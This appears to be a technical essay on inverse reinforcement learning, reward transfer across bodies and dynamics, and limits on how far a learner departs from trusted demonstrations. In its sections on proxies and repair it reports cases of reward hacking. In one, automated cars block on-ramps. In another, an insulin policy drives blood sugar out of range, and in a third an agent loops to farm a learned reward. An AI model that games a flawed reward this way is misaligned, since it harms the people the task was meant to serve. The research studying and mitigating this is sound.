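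Inference then means finding the r under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. Suppose the walker's only choice is which route to take at S, and arriving at G is worth 10. Larger rewards make the modelled walker less random. With the gate open and no penalty for entering the bed, the shortcut returns 7.29 and the detour 3.87, so the detour's probability under the model is 1/(1 + e^3.42), or about 3 percent. If entering the bed costs 10, the shortcut's return falls to −0.81 and the detour's probability rises to 99 percent. A single detour when the gate is open is therefore about 31 times as likely under the reward with the penalty as under the one without it.

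If the gate was locked, the detour was the only route, so it has probability 1 under either reward. The recording then provides no evidence about the flowers, and a learner that doesn't know whether the gate was locked can't tell how much to infer from it.

### Separating the reward from the demonstrator's dynamics

With large state spaces, solving these equations anew for every candidate reward takes too long. AIRL, the algorithm that Fu and colleagues introduced, learns the reward and a policy side by side. It alternates between collecting runs from the current policy, training a network called a discriminator to tell those runs from the demonstrations, and improving the policy so that the discriminator has a harder task. The discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator, and it has a fixed form:

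D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

The algorithm has access to π, the policy it is training, so only f has to be learned. The policy's reward for each transition is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Averaged over the policy's actions, −log π is its entropy, so the policy is trained to maximise the return on f plus entropy, the same objective the demonstrator is assumed to maximise.

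Training converges when the policy behaves like the demonstrator. The discriminator then cannot distinguish the two, so D is ½ everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. By the equations above, this logarithm is Q − V, the advantage, which compares the value of an action with the value of the state. GAIL's discriminator also ends at ½ everywhere, but it contains no separate f from which to recover a reward.

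The advantage can mislead a learner with a different body even when it explains the demonstrator perfectly. In the garden with the gate locked to the demonstrator and no randomness, a step up from S is the demonstrator's best move, so its advantage is 0. A step to the right bumps into the gate and wastes a move, which loses a tenth of the 0.39 that S is worth, so its advantage is −0.039. Beyond the gate, stepping right towards G would be the best move for anyone, so its advantage there is 0. Suppose a learner with the key is given these advantages as its reward for pairs of state and action. The shortcut earns −0.039, because the reward includes the demonstrator's loss at the locked gate, and the detour earns 0, so the learner walks around a gate it could go through.

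This is an instance of reward shaping. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that replacing a reward r with

r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

never changes which policy is best, whatever function Φ of the state one picks. Over a run, each state's Φ is added on entry and subtracted on exit, so the terms cancel except at the ends. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't distinguish r from its shaped versions. But if the reward is a function of state and action alone, the shaping term has the demonstrator's s′ built into it. When the same action takes the learner somewhere else, the terms no longer cancel.

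AIRL's remedy is to split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to hold the reward and h the shaping. In the garden, g would be 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, h would hold the value of each cell to the demonstrator, and the engineer would pass only g on to the learner. Fu and colleagues let g depend only on the state to keep shaping out of it. If g also depended on the action, it could encode where the action leads in the original environment and so absorb the shaping term.

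### When g is the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy a condition called decomposability, the true reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator fits the noisy model, and training has converged.

Their argument runs as follows. Suppose a reward r′ over states explains the demonstrator as well as the true reward r. Then the two must differ by a shaping term:

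r′(s) = r(s) + γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

This has to hold for every action, and neither reward depends on the action, so all the states reachable from s in one step must have the same φ. We call two such states linked. If chains of links connect every state to every other, as decomposability requires, φ is the same everywhere and r′ differs from r only by a constant.

An ordinary grid can fail this condition. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard and the walker must move one cell horizontally or vertically at each step, every step leads to a cell of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. The inferred reward may then contain a bonus for white cells and a penalty for black ones. The bonus makes no difference to the demonstrator, who has to alternate between colours, but a learner that can move diagonally could stay on white cells and collect it at every step. The grid meets the condition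 if the walker can also stand still, because a white cell then leads to itself as well as to its black neighbours.

Even the leftover constant is harmless only if all runs last equally long. If a walk ended on arrival at G, a small bonus for every step would encourage the learner to delay getting there.

### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics was optimal. With a reward over states and actions, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and the resulting policy did only slightly better than random.

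They then tried two harder transfers, each time inferring a reward in one environment and training a fresh policy on it in another. For comparison, they ran the policy GAIL had learned in the first environment unchanged in the second. They also tested GAN-GCL, an earlier method for inferring rewards that evaluates whole runs at once.

In the first transfer, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. In the demonstrations it passed a wall on the left side, but in the test that side was closed and it had to pass on the right. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards and GAIL's policy sent the point along the old path, into the wall. GAIL's policy scored −29.9 and GAN-GCL about −41.

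The second transfer changed the learner's body. The demonstrator was a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, and the learner was the same ant with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. Trained on the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. It scored 130.3, averaged over five runs. GAIL's policy scored −58.8, GAN-GCL's scored about −44, and none of the alternatives moved forward. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the inferred reward was good enough to produce a new gait but yielded less than half of the achievable score.

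These results from 2017 were important because they showed a learner finding a movement the demonstrator had never made. They are weaker evidence against state matching, because AIRL's policy was trained in the new body and GAIL's was not. A fairer comparison would be with a state-matching learner like SAIL, which practises in its own body and did well on an ant with shortened legs.

The reverse caution applies to AIRL's bad scores in Liu and colleagues' comparison. They appear to have run AIRL directly on the altered bodies, so it inferred the reward under the learner's dynamics. Fu and colleagues followed the order the theory calls for, inferring the reward under the demonstrator's dynamics and then changing the body.

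### Can a reward over states explain a gait?

AIRL's strict form of reward can't explain some behavior. In Liu and colleagues' example, a demonstrator jumps back and forth between A and B although staying put is possible, and no reward of AIRL's form makes that the preferred choice. The shaping term h can't change which policy is best, so the preference would have to come from g, which depends only on the state. If one of the two states is worth more, the best plan is to stay there, and if they are worth the same, there is no reason to prefer jumping.

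Liu and colleagues regard walking and running as extensions of this example. But a simulated robot's state normally includes the speeds of its joints, so a leg halfway through its forward swing is in a different state from the same leg on its way back. A reward for moving forwards can then favour the whole cycle over standing still. In Fu and colleagues' tests with an unchanged body, state-only AIRL scored 1,089 on the ant, compared with 1,239 for AIRL with actions included and 1,538 for the demonstrator, but on the half-cheetah it scored 892 against 1,840. A state-only reward can evidently produce a periodic gait, but leaving out actions can lower the score substantially.

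### Training a new policy on an old reward

A more serious objection is that a learned reward may work only for the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. They inferred their rewards from a simulated judge's comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, not from demonstrations. But reward transfer requires the same step, since a learner with a new body always has to train a new policy from scratch.

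McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained on the half-cheetah task while the reward was being learned, from one million to eight million steps. With longer training, the first policy got better, but new policies trained on the learned reward got worse. The researchers suspect that a good first policy supplies mostly examples of good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about the bad behaviour that every new policy starts with.

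A smaller experiment shows one way this can happen. An agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policy rarely left that room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward outside it, and the reward network sometimes gave cells there falsely high values. Some new policies headed for those cells and earned almost no actual reward. Averaging five separately trained reward networks reduced the false peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first.

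Sapora and colleagues found the same weakness in rewards inferred from demonstrations, even when the environment stayed the same. They gave a GAIL-like algorithm 100 demonstrations and trained new policies on its final reward. The new ant policy had a negative score, and the hopper, walker and humanoid policies stopped improving well short of the demonstrator. They trace the problem to how modern methods save computation. Older methods trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, so they tested each reward by retraining on it. Modern methods, including AIRL, improve the policy only a little after each change.

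Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, saved GAIL's discriminator every five rounds and used each copy to score behaviour ranging from clumsy to expert. The early copies could identify clumsy behaviour. The final copy, which was last trained on subtle differences between a good policy and the demonstrator, gave clumsy behaviour more reward than skilled behaviour. Its reward would steer a new policy in the wrong direction from the start.

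This suggests keeping what the discriminator learned early in training, which Luo and colleagues do by averaging all the saved discriminators. Sapora and colleagues store the runs of every past policy and keep training on them, average five discriminators, and occasionally reset the policy to random. With these changes, new policies came much closer to the demonstrator, though they still learned slowly on the walker and the ant.

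To speed up learning, Sapora and colleagues add a shaping term based on a function Φ, which they find with an evolutionary method. In each of 300 generations, they train a policy from scratch with each of 64 slightly different versions of Φ, then give more weight to the versions that led to faster learning when producing the next generation. The shaping term uses the state the learner actually reaches, so it cancels over a run in any body. This differs from the harmful shaping that AIRL tries to remove, which has the demonstrator's next state built in.

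In two tests where the dynamics changed, the complete method, EvIL, also beat behavioural cloning and the same inferred reward without shaping. In one, 5 percent of the learner's actions were random. In the other, which was harder, limb lengths and joint ranges varied at random. EvIL needs a lot of practice, so Sapora and colleagues recommend it where a reasonably accurate simulator exists. They did not compare it with a state-matching learner that could practise in the new body.

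A reward that passes one retraining test can still fail when a policy is trained on it for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. In the blood-sugar task, though, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the original had. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair. That advice is hard to follow when the learner is more capable than whoever supplied the data, which is the case that interests advocates of reward inference.

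### Making the reward hold across bodies

Saving old discriminators addresses forgetting but not shaping, and AIRL's solution to shaping rules out rewards that depend on actions. Luo and colleagues try to remove shaping while still allowing such rewards. Their method, DARL, maps each state and action to a code and trains the code to carry as little information as possible about the next state. The discriminator receives only the code, so it has little information about the next state from which to learn shaping.

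They then changed gravity, drawing 20 values between roughly half and nearly twice the normal strength, and trained new policies on each learned reward. After every update, they checked whether the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether the policy had improved. On four simulated robots, DARL's reward agreed with the true reward in 91 to 94 percent of updates, while the reward from state-only AIRL agreed in 29 to 61 percent, often no better than chance. DARL's policies also performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. DARL's results depend on how strongly it suppresses information about the next state, because too much suppression also removes useful information.

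Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL and blame its failures on the reinforcement learning algorithms run inside it. PPO learns only from the current policy's runs, while SAC reuses old ones. In five transfers between mazes or between ants, inferring the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Inferring the reward with SAC worked badly. The choice of algorithm is probably not the whole explanation, since Luo and colleagues used PPO and still got unreliable rewards from AIRL.

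The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. It replaces decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the best policy. The paper proves that random matrices almost always satisfy this condition and concludes that AIRL's framework isn't at fault. But the condition can't guarantee that the reward transfers. If there are two states and a single action that swaps them, P − I has rank 1, as required, yet the demonstrator never has a choice, so their behaviour is consistent with any reward.

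A different approach compares several demonstrators. People who share a goal have different habits, and if an engineer pools their recordings, the inferred reward may pick up the habits of whoever contributed most. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) keeps groups of demonstrators separate and penalises any reward whose predictions fit some groups better than others. On a grid where three groups of very unequal size took different paths to the same corner, ordinary inference largely reproduced the common paths, while the penalised version gave weight to all of them.

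They also inferred rewards for simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, then trained new policies after changing the robots' physical properties. When they varied body mass, the penalty improved performance on three of five robots over a wide range of changes and did no harm on the other two. They chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, which makes the result look better than it should. The method also depends on the demonstrators differing in the right way. If everyone in the garden lacked the key, they would all go around the hedge, and the detour would look like part of their common goal.

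*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) separates goal and dynamics more directly. It trains one network to represent the goal of a run and another to represent how the body and surroundings respond, so that a learner can combine a known goal with known dynamics in a pairing it has never seen. This method beat earlier transferable-reward methods on simulated control tasks and a simulated robot, though the learner still needed a little guidance in the new setting.

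### Asking for a more useful demonstration

If recordings from a locked garden give no information about the flowers, the engineer can unlock the gate and ask the demonstrator to walk again. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. The learner chooses which dynamics the demonstrator should face next from a list of possibilities, such as different weights or frictions for an object a robot must move.

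The algorithm first goes through the list in order to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each entry, it then calculates how much the demonstrator's best behaviour would change if the still-uncertain parts of the reward changed, and it requests a demonstration where the change would be largest. Changing the penalty for the bed can determine the best route from S when the gate is open, but it hardly affects the route when the gate is locked, so another demonstration with the gate locked would add almost nothing.

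Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial phase, the learner's worst loss across the listed dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are listed. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the demonstrator is, although an error about the randomness adds only a proportionate loss. The assumption about features is harder to relax. If the engineer hasn't included the flower bed among the features, the learner may not be able to represent the demonstrator's reason for sparing it, even after watching the demonstrator walk past an open gate.

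## The case for departing from the demonstration only within limits

Once a learner has inferred a reward, it no longer has to stay close to the demonstration, so an error in the reward can lead it arbitrarily far away. A middle view is that the learner should use the reward to look for better routes, but with a limit on how far it departs from behaviour people already trust.

An early hybrid method, *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), trained a simulated car mainly to match a human driver's occupancy, with an added penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road. The car drove significantly farther with the penalty than without it. The methods below mostly reverse these roles, optimising a reward and using trusted behaviour to constrain the learner.

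### A reward that is right almost everywhere

Suppose the demonstrator in the garden had the key and would count a trampled bed as a loss of 5. The learner wrongly assumes the gate was locked, and infers that arriving at G earns 1 and nothing else matters. This inferred reward is correct in all ten cells of the detour and in the gateway. It is wrong only in the cell with the bed, but the best route under it goes through that cell.

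A planner systematically favors falsely high rewards in places the data hardly covers, as in McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured how much damage this can do. In a traffic simulator, they trained a few automated cars to maximise average speed, although the true aim was to shorten everyone's commute. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Their true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a policy modelled on human drivers.

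The same thing happened with a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on the ratings of a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 before training to 9.16 after. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats this as a general pattern in which too much optimisation against a learned reward eventually harms the true objective.

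In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a reward model on a twelfth of their usual data. Their simulated agent collected more and more of the learned reward but reached its goal less often, because it had learned to walk in loops. That reward did not come from demonstrations, but a reward inferred from demonstrations can go wrong in the same way.

### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

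Laidlaw and colleagues start from a policy that people trust, which in imitation learning could be the demonstrator's. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of that policy. Let κ be the correlation, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the trusted policy. "Improvement" means the learner's average reward minus the trusted policy's, with averages weighted by occupancy. Then

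true improvement ≥ (1/κ) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − κ²) · χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the learner's occupancy is from the trusted one:

χ² = Σ_s ρ_learner(s)² / ρ_trusted(s) − 1

The proof uses the difference between the proxy reward and κ times the true reward, which has variance 1 − κ² under the trusted policy. Moving from the trusted occupancy to the learner's can shift the average of this difference by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the proxy's gain can exceed κ times the true gain by at most that amount. With κ at 0.8 and χ² at 0.25, this limit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the proxy then rises by 0.4, the true reward rises by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125.

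The general result is stated for state-action pairs, but it also holds for states alone when the reward depends only on states. Like the bound for state matching, the result does not use the dynamics, so in the states-only case the trusted policy can belong to a demonstrator with a different body.

Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − κ²). A discriminator network estimates how many times more often the learner visits each state than the trusted policy does, and the algorithm lowers the reward there in proportion. If the learner visits a state 100 times as often, the penalty is proportional to 100. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers of language models commonly use for this purpose, instead penalises the logarithm of the ratio, about 4.6, so it discourages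 visits to states that are rare under the trusted policy less strongly.

Those developers also penalise changes in the model's action probabilities rather than in its occupancy. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot whose whole reply counts as one action, but they differ over many steps. Suppose a trusted policy has a 1 percent chance per step of entering a bad state permanently, and the learner has a 2 percent chance. Their action probabilities are almost the same, but with γ at 0.99 the share of discounted time in the bad state rises from about a half to about two thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The case for penalising changes in occupancy is even stronger when the learner has a different body, for the same reason that copying actions fails.

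They tested both kinds of limit on four tasks with many steps. The scores below are the median true reward over five runs, with both limits in their chi-squared form. Higher is better, and the traffic and blood-sugar scores are in thousands.

| Task | No limit | Trusted policy | Limit on action probabilities | Limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
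| Blood-sugar control | −599.0 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic response | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

A limit on occupancy made a previously disastrous reward useful. In traffic and blood-sugar control, the learner achieved about 85 percent of the improvement over the trusted policy that training on the true reward would have given. A limit on action probabilities gave no improvement in the blood-sugar task, where the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly smaller doses stayed close to the trusted policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

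The result is less encouraging in the pandemic task, where the limited learner gained only about 11 percent of what was available. This suggests that much better policies existed but were too far from the trusted one.

### Improving on the demonstrator in the worst case

A limit can also apply to what the learner stands to lose, with no restriction on where it goes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, have the engineer write down a class of rewards that the demonstrator might have had. The learner then chooses π to maximise

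min over r in the class of [learner's return on r − demonstrator's return on r]

The quantity in brackets is the learner's margin over the demonstrator. Copying the demonstrator exactly gives a margin of 0 under every reward, so a learner that can copy will depart only if it does at least as well as the demonstrator under all of them.

In the garden, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and entering the bed gives an additional −c, without discounting. The detour's return is −9 and the shortcut's is −3 − c, so the shortcut's margin over the detour is 6 − c. If the engineer believes that c lies between 0 and 20, the worst margin is 6 − 20 = −14, and the learner takes the detour. If the engineer believes that c is at most 4, the worst margin is +2, and the learner takes the shortcut.

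If the gardener opens the five-step passage through the hedge, its margin is 4 for any value of c, so the learner uses it even when c could be 20. A learner with a strict limit on distance from the demonstration could not use it, because the demonstrator never walked there.

The learner's choice can also depend on whether it maximises its worst-case return or its worst-case margin over the demonstrator. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) proposes maximising the worst-case return, and gives an example in which this guarantees 90 while a rule against falling short of the expert guarantees only 70. The garden example can instead give a reason to prefer the margin. Suppose the bed is worthless but walking along the hedge may have been worth anything from 0 to 10 to the demonstrator. The detour then returns between −9 and 1, and the shortcut always returns −3. Maximising the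 worst return leads the learner to take the shortcut, while maximising the worst margin leads it to take the detour, because the shortcut could leave it 4 behind the demonstrator. The margin rule favours the demonstrated route, which seems right when the demonstrator may have known something the learner doesn't.

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game between the learner and an opponent who picks the reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the engineer knows whether each feature is good or bad. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. After the last round, the learner acts by picking one of the rounds' policies at random at the start of each run. The number of rounds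 needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

They tested this in a driving game with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. An older algorithm that matches feature totals reproduced both the speed and the collision rate, while their algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit things, colliding 2.23 times and leaving the road 8 times per second. Their algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road.

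But the learner did exactly the same with no demonstrator, so the improvement came from what the engineer had said about the features. When Syed and Schapire add the negative of every feature, so that speed or collisions could be good or bad, the largest margin over the demonstrator that the learner can guarantee drops to zero, and the learner only imitates.

The size of the class determines where a learner falls between the two approaches. The rule becomes state matching if the class contains every reward over states between −Rmax and Rmax, and the planning step of reward inference if the class contains a single reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that moves within this range as data arrives. The method lowers the weight of rewards under which the demonstrator did badly and raises the weight of those under which the learner's own latest choice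 does badly.

The penalty on distance belongs to this family as well. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took the class of all rewards that have correlation κ with the proxy and worked out the worst one for any given policy. If p is the proxy improvement, the worst-case true improvement is

κ · p − √(1 − κ²) · √(χ² − p²)

For the earlier example, with κ at 0.8, χ² at 0.25 and p at 0.4, this gives 0.14, slightly better than the 0.125 that Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees. In tests, learners trained on this formula had better worst-case scores than those trained with ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward.

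### Repairing the reward after seeing where it leads

Both kinds of limit leave the flawed reward as it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, whose method the last section mentioned for its behaviour in long training, uses the trusted policy to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill add a learned correction g to the original reward and repeat four steps:

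1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a trusted one.
3. Have a person say which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust g so that the corrected reward agrees with the answers.

In the garden, the learner's reward ignores the flowers, so it presents a run over the flower bed, and the person prefers the trusted run along the detour. The correction could raise the reward along the detour or lower it along the shortcut over the flower bed. The choice matters because a learner with an inflated reward for the detour might keep taking it after the gardener had opened the passage.

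The training objective favours lowering rewards over raising them. If the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, a penalty keeps the correction g near zero on the preferred run, so most of the change is made to the rejected one. If it ranked the pair correctly, the penalty keeps g near zero on both. This suits rewards that are too optimistic, which the paper treats as the usual case, and the penalties fade over the rounds in case the reward is wrong in some other way. The learner still can't tell from the comparison whether the gate or the bed was the problem. If it lowers the reward for the gate, it may later avoid gates that open onto gravel.

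The paper tested the method on the four tasks in the table above. After two rounds of corrections, the method was well ahead of every alternative in three tasks and level with the best in traffic control. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative in all four tasks, including learners that kept the original reward and stayed close to the trusted policy. It also surpassed the trusted policy in every task, and even a randomly initialised policy worked as the point of comparison. So the trusted policy need not be good, as long as its runs give the person something useful to compare.

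The evidence has two weaknesses. A program, rather than people, generated the answers from the true reward with some randomness. The paper's proof that the learner ends up at least as good as the trusted policy assumes error-free answers, comparisons of every pair of runs, and a corrected reward that fits all the answers, and it applies only once the learner's policy has stopped changing.

Repair allows a departure of any size if the person approves of the result, but somebody has to watch the bad behaviour before it can be corrected. This matters little in a simulator, whereas in a real garden the flowers are already gone by the time the person objects.

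### Harmless shortcuts and the limit on distance

A limit on distance doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. If the demonstrator went through the gate in one run out of ten, the shortcut's χ² is about 2.1 (with γ at 0.9, and a walker who stays at G), and if it was one run in a hundred, χ² is 17.6. If the demonstrator never went through, χ² is infinite, even when the ground behind the gate is bare. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can't certify any improvement that depends on states or actions the trusted policy never visits. The bound therefore can't certify any benefit a learner gets from a key the demonstrator lacked.

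In practice the barrier is lower because the discriminator only estimates the ratio of occupancies. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's learners visited states unknown to the trusted policy because the discriminator had too little training, and that more training reduced these visits considerably. An engineer who relies on a weak discriminator to let the learner reach such states gives up the guarantee without knowing in which states it fails.

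Some methods relax the limit as training goes on, but a better reply is to describe states by their features. Liu, Sun and Zheng also derive a version of their method for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Described this way, a bare cell in the new passage is like any bare cell on the detour, so the learner can already infer its value from the demonstrations. It can't infer how bad trampling flowers is, since the demonstrator never did it, so a learner that plans for the worst case still avoids the flower bed. This approach can distinguish the passage from the bed, which a limit on cells can't do, but only if somebody has listed flowers as a feature.

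### How tight the limit should be

The formula for λ depends on κ, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but an engineer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one that scored best on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that this is impossible in practice. They chose κ by worst-case return instead, and their values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar, but they concede that there is no principled way to select κ.

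The garden example shows a deeper difficulty, which is that a high correlation in states the trusted policy visits is no evidence about states it never visits. The reward that ignores the flower bed agrees with the true reward in every cell of the detour, so κ is 1 and the formula sets λ to 0. Only the separate condition that the learner must not enter states the trusted policy never enters protects the flowers. An engineer who applied the formula without this condition would send the learner straight over them.

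Defenders can answer that the limit's strength need not be chosen exactly. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, limits on occupancy worked over a wider range of strengths than limits on action probabilities. If the limit is too tight, the learner stays near the demonstrator and misses an improvement, but a limit that is too loose may do more harm, as in the traffic result. This favours starting with a tight limit, at least when the trusted policy is competent and the learner can follow it.

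### Who chooses the class of rewards

Under the worst-case rule, the difficulty becomes choosing the class of rewards. In the garden, the learner's route depended on whether the engineer set the bed's maximum cost at 4 or 20, and neither number came from a demonstration. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states that the guarantee covers the true cost function only if the chosen class contains it. If the class has no term for flowers, the shortcut's worst margin is +6, so the learner takes it.

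Tests by Liu, Sun and Zheng show a mild case of this. Their feature-based learner did best when the worst-case reward used the features it had trained with. Its performance declined when they evaluated it on features of the true reward that training had left out, while the performance of the learner that assumed no features hardly changed. A larger class of rewards protects against more omissions but permits fewer departures from the demonstration.

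Still, the engineer has less to decide than the range from 0 to 20 suggests. The shortcut's margin changes sign at c = 6, so the engineer only needs to know whether trampling the bed could be worse than taking six extra steps. Most people could answer that without knowing the exact value of c, or could ask the demonstrator. When it isn't even clear whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative, which makes the learner more cautious about that feature.

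The two purer approaches also involve choosing a class, since each amounts to using either a very large class or a class of one. If the class is written down, someone who knows the garden can at least see that the class leaves out flowers.

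## What state matching loses when the learner cannot or need not follow the route

When the learner's abilities differ from the demonstrator's, state matching can go wrong in two ways. A less able learner can't follow the demonstrator's route, so it has to settle for an alternative that depends on how the engineer measures distance. A more able learner can follow the route, but may waste its extra abilities by doing so.

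### A robot that can only stack slowly

*Against mimicry*, an essay by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the wiki Arbital, describes a learner less able than the demonstrator. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95 percent of attempts, the person finishes in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 percent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

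The person would want the robot to stack slowly, which they never do themselves. Christiano argues that under many natural definitions of the best copy, the robot should instead fail every time. He names three: maximizing the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimizing the KL divergence between their behavior, and making them as hard as possible to tell apart.

Whether he is right depends on the measure. Suppose the only outcomes are a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. The robot then differs from the person by these amounts, depending on how often it fails.

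| Measure | Robot never fails | Fails 5 percent of the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one run of each has the same outcome (higher is closer) | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This KL divergence is infinite for any policy that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. For a policy that always fails, it is only ln 20, about 3.0. In the other direction, from the person to the robot, the divergence is infinite for every policy, because the person stacks fast and the robot never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL and related methods approximately minimise, also favours constant failure, but only slightly.

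Total variation doesn't support Christiano's claim. It is 0.95 for any failure rate of 5 percent or more, so it gives no reason to prefer a robot that fails once in twenty attempts over one that always fails. An ideal observer who sees one run and guesses whether the demonstrator or the robot made it will be right 97.5 percent of the time with either robot.

A defender of state matching can fairly reply that the table compares timed behaviours, not states. A slow stack passes through the same arrangements of blocks as a fast one. Suppose each recording lasts 60 seconds, a collapse also takes 3 seconds, and the observer notes only whether the stack is unfinished, standing or collapsed. The person's shares of time are then 5, 90 and 5 percent. A robot that always stacks slowly has shares of 17, 83 and 0 percent. Its total variation distance from the person is 0.12, compared with 0.90 for a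 robot that always fails. The KL divergence is now also lower for slow stacking, at 0.13 compared with 2.85 for failing.

State matching therefore picks slow stacking by a wide margin. However, the robot could match the demonstrator's states slightly more closely by also knocking over one pile in twenty, because an exact match includes the demonstrator's failures.

### When speed is part of the target

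Christiano's objection applies again if the engineer includes speed in the state or matches transitions between video frames, because a slow hand moves less from one frame to the next. It applied to Takebayashi and colleagues' speed-limited point, which was trained to match a mixture of slow and fast demonstrations. The spread of their results suggests that each of the 20 trained policies either always reached the goal or never did, which would mean that plain matching worked in about three of the 20 training runs.

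An existing method that gives less weight to poor demonstrations succeeded in 20 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent for plain matching and 90 percent for weighting by feasibility. The fast demonstrations were unsuitable for this learner, though they weren't poor.

Engineers can also separate the route from the pace. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a method that keeps a demonstration's path but replaces its timing, using a model of how fast people move along a given path. The method is meant to speed robots up, and the resulting policy stacks a three-cup pyramid 4.2 times as fast as an earlier accelerated policy and succeeds more than twice as often. A slow robot could presumably use the same separation to follow the path more slowly. But according to the paper, a human pace may exceed the robot's limits on velocity, acceleration or torque,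 so the controller still has to respect them.

### When the states or steps are out of reach

Slowness does little harm if the learner can eventually reach the demonstrated states. Reversing the roles in the garden shows what happens when it can't. The demonstrator has the key and walks straight through to G, while the learner is locked out. If γ is 0.9 and walkers stay at G after arriving, the detour's distance from the demonstration is 0.51, compared with 0.90 for waiting at S. State matching therefore still sends the learner to G by the detour, its only route.

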